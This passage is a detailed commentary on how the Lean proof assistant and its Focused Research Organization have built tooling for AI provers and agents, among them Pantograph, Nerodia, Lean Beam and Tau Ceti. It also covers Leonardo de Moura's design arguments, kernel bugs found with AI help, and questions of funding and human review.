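Pantograph also accepts draft proofs in which a model has written `sorry` in place of the difficult parts, and it turns each `sorry` into a goal for the search. LeanDojo could not do this because it extracted data and ran proofs in separate parts of the system. LeanDojo also did not support the `have` tactic, which people often use to state intermediate claims when writing proofs by hand.

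Large companies could build their own tools. ByteDance wrote a Python interface, LooKeng, for Seed-Prover, and Rute guessed that DeepMind's team had enough Lean experts to modify Lean itself for AlphaProof. Both companies reached medal level at the Olympiad without a standard tool. The lack of one was harder on small teams and made research harder to compare. Yang and colleagues could not fairly compare ReProver with earlier Lean provers, partly because those provers used other interfaces, including Meta's private one.

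### De Moura's offer and what researchers asked for

In July 2022, while still at Microsoft, de Moura wrote in Rute's thread that his team was committed to making Lean "the best platform for research on AI math assistants". He pointed out that Lean 4 already gave users many more APIs (functions that other programs can call) than Lean 3, and offered to add others that AI researchers might need. He was particularly interested in projects that could benefit many Lean users.

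The researchers mostly wanted someone to maintain the tools. Zhangir Azerbayev, whose demonstration de Moura had just praised, asked for officially supported versions of lean-step and lean-gym, documented well enough for researchers to adapt. Lacroix offered to share Meta's code if someone planned to maintain the same capabilities in Lean 4.

De Moura hoped that research would automatically benefit users, and Rute explained why it did not. To train a model, researchers need Python to call Lean. A person writing a proof needs a tactic or editor plugin that calls the model. A team with time for only one interface will build the one for training, and its model may never reach Lean's users. Rute proposed that Lean support calls in both directions with similar APIs, so that turning a research model into a usable tool would take little extra work.

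### The FRO's first three years

The new Lean FRO took up most of these requests in its roadmap for August 2023 to July 2024. Under "Machine Learning integration", it planned data extraction tools, a REPL and a training environment like lean-gym. A common interface for suggesting tactics, selecting lemmas and translating mathematics into Lean was to come later. Kim Morrison, who already maintained the REPL, was to lead the work. The FRO left it to outsiders to train models and run services.

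The results fell short of the plan. In October 2024 Rute told Ünsal that the Lean organisation had not put much effort into standardising how programs interact with Lean. Rute may have been judging from the outside, but Morrison gave a similar assessment two months later. In *AI for Math fund*, a discussion of a new grant programme, Morrison (2024) listed basic infrastructure that was still missing, including better extraction tools, Python bindings for a REPL and a replacement for the existing REPL, which Morrison described as past its use-by date. Morrison added that this would be the work to do with infinite time.

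Leaving the tools to outsiders also has problems. Shreyas Srinivas argued in the same discussion that universities do not value such work when they hire, and asked who would maintain the tools after the grants ran out. Leni Aniva, Pantograph's main developer, proposed it as the REPL's successor and expected to maintain it for as long as the research project that depended on it was active, after which colleagues at Stanford could take over. This is a more definite commitment than most such tools have, but it still ties a shared tool to one research group. Auguste Poiroux built on the existing REPL with LeanInteract, a Python package released in April 2025 that made the REPL's latest features available for a dozen older versions of Lean.

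By then the Lean FRO had adopted what it called a "partner-first" approach to AI. In its second-year roadmap, for August 2024 to July 2025, it planned to give AI organisations tools and data so that they could do the research. Its priorities were datasets for partners such as the French AI company Mistral, a chat assistant for the VS Code editor, and support for Moogle 2.0, a search engine for Lean code and documentation. The roadmap no longer listed the REPL or the training environment. Mistral released Leanstral, a coding agent for Lean, in March 2026.

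The Lean FRO still mentioned AI research in its vision, but none of the eight deliverables in its third-year roadmap was about AI. The closest was a promise of sample code for connecting Lean to C, Rust and Python. AI provers benefited from general improvements such as the `grind` tactic, and the FRO may have helped AI companies in ways not listed in a roadmap. Still, users in 2025 had little reason to expect an official way to run proofs from Python soon.

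### Nerodia and Lean Beam

That changed with the Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027, which would make Nerodia the supported way to call Lean from Python. The FRO's reasoning is that Python dominates AI and its users can't realistically be expected to switch languages. With Nerodia, a programmer can write a function in Lean and call it from Python like any other function. Nerodia automatically converts values such as numbers between the two languages.

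In August, Nerodia was still a proof of concept with a very limited API. It is more general than lean-gym or Pantograph, so someone still has to write the Lean functions that run tactics and return proof states. It also requires Lean 4.33 or later, so it doesn't work with the many older projects and benchmarks that LeanInteract was built to support.

The plan's other tool, Lean Beam, is for AI agents. It mainly lets them try code at a given position in a file without changing the file. If an agent has written the first two steps of the odd-square proof and is unsure which witness to use, it can use Beam to try 2k² + k and 2k² + 2k at the next line, each followed by `lia`. Lean has already processed the file up to that point, so it runs both candidates from the saved state and reports that only the second works. Without such a tool, the agent might create a scratch file for each attempt or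 rebuild the project after every edit.

Beam consists of an extension to Lean's language server and a small local program, the broker, which passes requests from agents to one or more running servers. In December 2024, Sebastian Ullrich had written in Ünsal's thread that the language server made sense for editor plugins, but that he saw no reason to use it for machine learning when specialised interfaces like Pantograph existed. A coding agent, however, works much like a person with an editor, because it needs the surrounding file as well as the goal. Beam also supports tree search, because it can continue from the result of an earlier trial. Its developers recommend a clean build of the whole project for the final check.

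In April 2026, the Lean Beam page on its author's GitHub account described the tool as a former "personal internal project" that people should use at their own risk. The first numbered version came out on 7 July, and that month the documentation still said that Beam was not an official FRO product. By late August, the documentation had dropped this disclaimer and called Beam a preview that its developers were preparing for distribution with Lean. The code had also moved to the Lean organisation's account. In its new roadmap, the Lean FRO called Beam "strategically important" and explained that customers had asked for agent tools to ship with Lean.

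Beam had not shipped with Lean by early November. Reservoir (2026), Lean's package registry, listed it as a separate package, with version 0.2.0 released on 27 October and an update on 5 November. The FRO plans to include it with Lean by the end of February 2027.

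## Does de Moura put AI systems or human users first?

For most of Lean's history its users were people, and de Moura worked hard to serve them. Closing issues as quickly as possible comes first in the design philosophy he sets out in his 2025 slides. In The Peterman Post's interview *Creator of Lean*, he recalls that the first user, Jeremy Avigad, could ask for a feature and get it the same day. Avigad also persuaded him to base Lean on dependent type theory, even though it is much harder to implement, because serious mathematicians would not accept a simpler logic. When Gigante asked de Moura what had worked well in Lean, his answer included "Listen to your users."

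AI agents now use Lean alongside people, and de Moura says one design can serve both. This seems mostly right, because agents and people tend to need the same things. When their needs differ, the Lean FRO has to choose how to use its roughly 20 engineers, and in its latest plan it made the clearest of these choices with agents in mind.

### One design for both

De Moura argues in his February 2026 essay *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* that AI makes the choice of proof assistant matter more, because people and AI work together inside it. People have to read definitions and guide the proof, while models have to produce proofs efficiently and learn from their failures.

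De Moura's first argument is about tactics. A model can work through hundreds of low-level proof steps, just as it can work out a long sum, but the right tool does either job more efficiently. A strong tactic handles the routine steps and leaves the model to choose lemmas and decide how to split the proof into cases. He also wants tactics that a model can steer when a single call is not enough.

This argument was strongest when provers searched one tactic at a time and a shorter proof meant an exponentially smaller search. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem grew by more than a million lines a day, so a capable model can evidently write many steps itself. Shorter proofs still save work, because a model has to generate every line and someone then has to check and maintain the result. Agents also still use the tactics. The Lean FRO writes in its plan for September 2026 to February 2027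 that AI-generated proofs are becoming a major source of use for `grind` and for `bv_decide`, a tactic for fixed-width binary numbers.

Later developments have weakened de Moura's claim in the essay that a well-designed system produces proofs so short that checking speed is rarely the bottleneck. By October, de Moura called scalability "a major concern", because one repository had passed 50 million lines and people were proposing libraries of over a billion. The verified kernel con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. At the same rate per line, a billion lines would take about 11 hours, and external kernels cannot yet limit a recheck to the parts that have changed.

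Better evidence supports the essay's claim that good error messages help a model correct its mistakes, just as they help a person. Seed-Prover, for example, needed far fewer attempts on one Olympiad problem when it could repair failed proofs.

The last argument is that people must still read the formal statement. A model could translate it into English, but the translation might be wrong where correctness matters most. De Moura writes that if someone claims an important result, you need to inspect the statement itself and not an AI's summary.

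The description of a Lean proof can easily differ from the statement proved. *The Footprint Moved*, published by the small website Artificial Wasteland, reports an audit of the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove.

Someone who reads only the formal statement can't tell whether the Lean proof follows the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument, which other mathematicians would learn from, is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving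 the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no program can always translate it faithfully. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

### Ten agents in one weekend

A month after the essay, de Moura (2026) described an experiment in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*. Over one weekend, ten Claude agents built Radix, a small programming language inside Lean, and proved 52 theorems about it. They wrote about 7,400 lines and skipped no proofs, and de Moura wrote none of the code. He had given each agent the name and speciality of a well-known computer scientist, so "John Regehr" handled edge cases and "Xavier Leroy" handled verification strategy.

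Among other things, the agents proved five program optimisations correct. One of them, constant folding, simplifies arithmetic before a program runs. It can replace e + 0 with e if e is a number, but the slides list replacing e × 0 with 0 as unsound. Computing e might fail, for instance by reading past the end of an array, and the simplified program would then keep running where the original would have stopped.

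Constant folding also shows why someone should read the theorem statements. In the slides, the theorem is that if the original program runs to some result, the simplified program reaches the same result. It doesn't cover programs that fail, so on its own it would permit the e × 0 rule. This is a common way to state compiler correctness, and it may be all anybody needs here. But a person who heard only that the optimisation was "verified" would probably assume that the theorem guaranteed more than this.

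The agents' feedback on Lean surprised de Moura. He writes that the agents gave better reports than human users because they were more precise and explained which tactic failed on which pattern and why. He concludes, "Optimize Lean for AI too, not just humans." His list of changes includes error messages with structured data as well as prose, links from those messages to the documentation, faster startup and more examples. He also wants guides to the tags that determine which lemmas tactics use, and a way to print information that Lean normally hides.

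The comparison with human users is weak because this was a single trial, reported in slides, with no control group of people doing the same task. All ten agents were the same model, so they probably had many of the same difficulties. De Moura says the agents hit every edge case, but agents will not find many faults in a feature they avoid. He also reports that Claude avoided monadic code, the style in which Lean programs handle side effects, because it had too few examples to learn from.

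Human users had already made some of these points. In August 2025, a user named Ching-Tsun Chou wrote in *Discussion*, a thread that Rothgang (2025) started about the FRO's third-year roadmap, that Lean's tactics needed much better documentation and that the manual was very hard to understand without many examples. Seven months later, de Moura's list for agents included examples and documentation. He says that Claude, unlike most human users, reads the documentation. When one agent got stuck, he told it to read the pages on `grind`, and it could then continue.

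The FRO has since adopted the principle. Its current plan requires `grind` and `bv_decide` to serve agents and people equally well, including in their failure messages and manual explanations.

### The debugger

A debugger lets programmers pause a running program and inspect it. In the August 2025 thread, Eric Rodriguez was sad that the FRO had given a debugger for Lean lower priority and left it off the roadmap again, because he considered having a program print messages a poor substitute. A year later, the Lean FRO acknowledged that users keep asking for a debugger but ruled one out for the next six months, saying that agents are already very effective at isolating bugs and proposing fixes, so a debugger "matters less every month".

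De Moura's own experience fits this. He told The Peterman Post that when he asks an AI to isolate a problem in Lean, it writes metaprograms to test its guesses about the cause. But the FRO gives no figures, and users who can't afford an agent or don't want one get nothing in return. Agents also can't be the whole explanation, since the FRO had already postponed the debugger in 2025. The plan also mentions that compiler engineers' time is scarce. In June the Lean FRO (2026) counted over 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extensions, more than 12,000 per FRO engineer.

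### Hidden arguments and monthly releases

Printing hidden information seems to conflict with the essay's demand for readable notation. In the odd-square proof, Lean displays the product as `n * n`, which is short for `@HMul.hMul Nat Nat Nat (@instHMul Nat instMulNat) n n`. The long form specifies the types of the numbers and which definition of multiplication is used. People rarely want to see this, but an agent may need it when a lemma that seems to fit fails because two expressions look identical but differ in a hidden part.

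The long form can also become enormous, because Lean can store a repeated part once but printed text repeats it every time. If each level of an expression contains the level below it twice, 30 levels produce over a billion copies. De Moura therefore asked for a printer that shows the hidden arguments without this growth in size.

Readable notation matters to Lean's users. When Kim Morrison posted the February essay in a chat thread, *Leo on "Proof Assistants in the Age of AI"* (Morrison, 2026), Filippo Nuccio singled out its warning that mathematicians cannot engage with definitions buried in encoding details. The conflict between users' and agents' needs is easy to resolve, because Lean can print the same goal in a short form for people and a long form for agents. In March, de Moura's evidence that the long form would help agents was Claude's claim that it would, which he was still confirming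 with Anthropic.

Lean's monthly releases cause trouble for both AI systems and human users. Models have learned Lean from code written for older versions, and de Moura reports that version problems confused Claude while it was generating his slides. The releases also break people's files. At Artificial Wasteland, the newest release broke two of the 26 files and changed the list of axioms that Lean printed for eight theorems, even though the files had not changed.

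The FRO tries to make such changes less disruptive. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists new names for many lemmas. For example, `if_pos` is now `ite_eq_left`. The old names still work but trigger a warning that gives the replacement. This is as useful to a model as to a person, because a proof with the outdated name still compiles and the agent can learn the new name from the warning. For some other changes in the same release, the old code no longer works, and anyone affected has to edit it.

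De Moura presents the pace as an achievement, and AI has made it easier for him to maintain. In the Peterman Post interview, he describes wanting to change a feature that someone else's proofs relied on. He had an AI rewrite the proofs so that they didn't use the feature, although he didn't know what they were about.

### Who reviews AI-written mathematics?

Better tools for agents don't help Mathlib's 60 reviewers, and may give them more to read. The FRO has put AI-written mathematics in a separate library, Tau Ceti. Mathematicians choose its targets, agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every contribution against public criteria. By October, Tau Ceti had over 3 million lines, more than Mathlib. If Mathlib's reviewers split the reading evenly, each would have to read about 50,000 lines.

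Tau Ceti saves the reviewers work, but it fits poorly with de Moura's essay, which says people must read definitions. In Tau Ceti, an AI decides whether a new definition is good enough to enter the library. The FRO's two other AI projects keep people more involved with the statements. In Hex, a family of libraries for computer algebra, people write the specifications and agents write both the code and the proofs. Palomar is a public registry that rechecks proofs and publishes each theorem's exact statement along with reviewers' comments.

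### Proofs from strangers

De Moura told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians probably love Lean most because they can work with people they have never met. Such collaboration depends on Lean's kernel checking strangers' proofs reliably, and in the summer of 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in the kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the first fix on 22 July, for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later the FRO fixed the bug behind the false Collatz "disproof" and promised, in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), to invest in more independent checkers. The September release fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. In August, de Moura had described mistakes of his own, all of which the independent checker nanoda had caught. But nanoda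 accepted one of the new false proofs, so a second checker helps but can miss the same error.

The September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so mathematicians who check only their own work were in little danger. People who receive proofs from a source they can't trust are at risk, and there are many more of them now that AI systems write so much Lean code.

Besides fixing the bugs and adding internal safeguards, the FRO introduced a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a whole project in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it uses every kernel that ships with Lean. The FRO wants all users, not just experts, to run such checks routinely. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test site for checkers, and it had 36 of them when Breitner wrote about it in December. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept and considers speed last.

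AI also helped with the defence. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, because a bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well. In his October interview with Lorica, de Moura said two checkers were now verified and a third was coming soon.

### Who pays for Lean

De Moura's employer, AWS, is the FRO's largest donor. In the Peterman Post interview, he says that AWS's donations are meant to speed up Lean's development as a programming language and as a system for verifying software and hardware, work for which the FRO had lacked serious funding. AWS has an interest in this because it has a compiler for AI chips written in half a million lines of Lean.

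The FRO also can hardly ignore the "customers" who asked for agent tools to ship with Lean, because it must support itself by August 2028. Its plan does not name these customers.

In its funding, AWS seems to favour software over mathematics more than it favours AI over people, and some users wanted more focus on software. One wrote in the 2025 thread that Lean's real value was in safe and correct software, "not just to serve as a playground for reinforcement learning". Mathematicians might worry more, but they have their own donors, including the Simons Foundation's sister organisation and Alex Gerko.

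### Will people stop writing Lean?

De Moura's March slides end by forecasting that AI, not people, will write Lean, and that humans will read and audit it. The first part is coming true quickly. In August 2025 Rothgang still presumed that people did most formalisation of mathematics without AI. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he now uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model. Kevin Buzzard, who introduces the post, suspects he would not have believed it in 2024.

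In the Peterman Post interview, de Moura is less absolute. He expects people to keep writing specifications, since someone has to tell the AI what to build. He can also imagine people always writing some code, especially prototypes, which he considers the fun part. Many programmers dislike functional languages such as Lean, but he thinks they will mind less once they no longer write most of the code.

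There is less evidence so far for the prediction that humans will read and audit. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code, but according to Xena, as of mid-November nobody had systematically run the tests needed to interpret that code.

Some mathematicians want more than an audit. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes that he believes results verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. De Moura expects that some people will always polish proofs to communicate ideas to others, much as some still make furniture by hand. Friedman, though, sees studying the proof as part of knowing the theorem, so a machine cannot do it for him.
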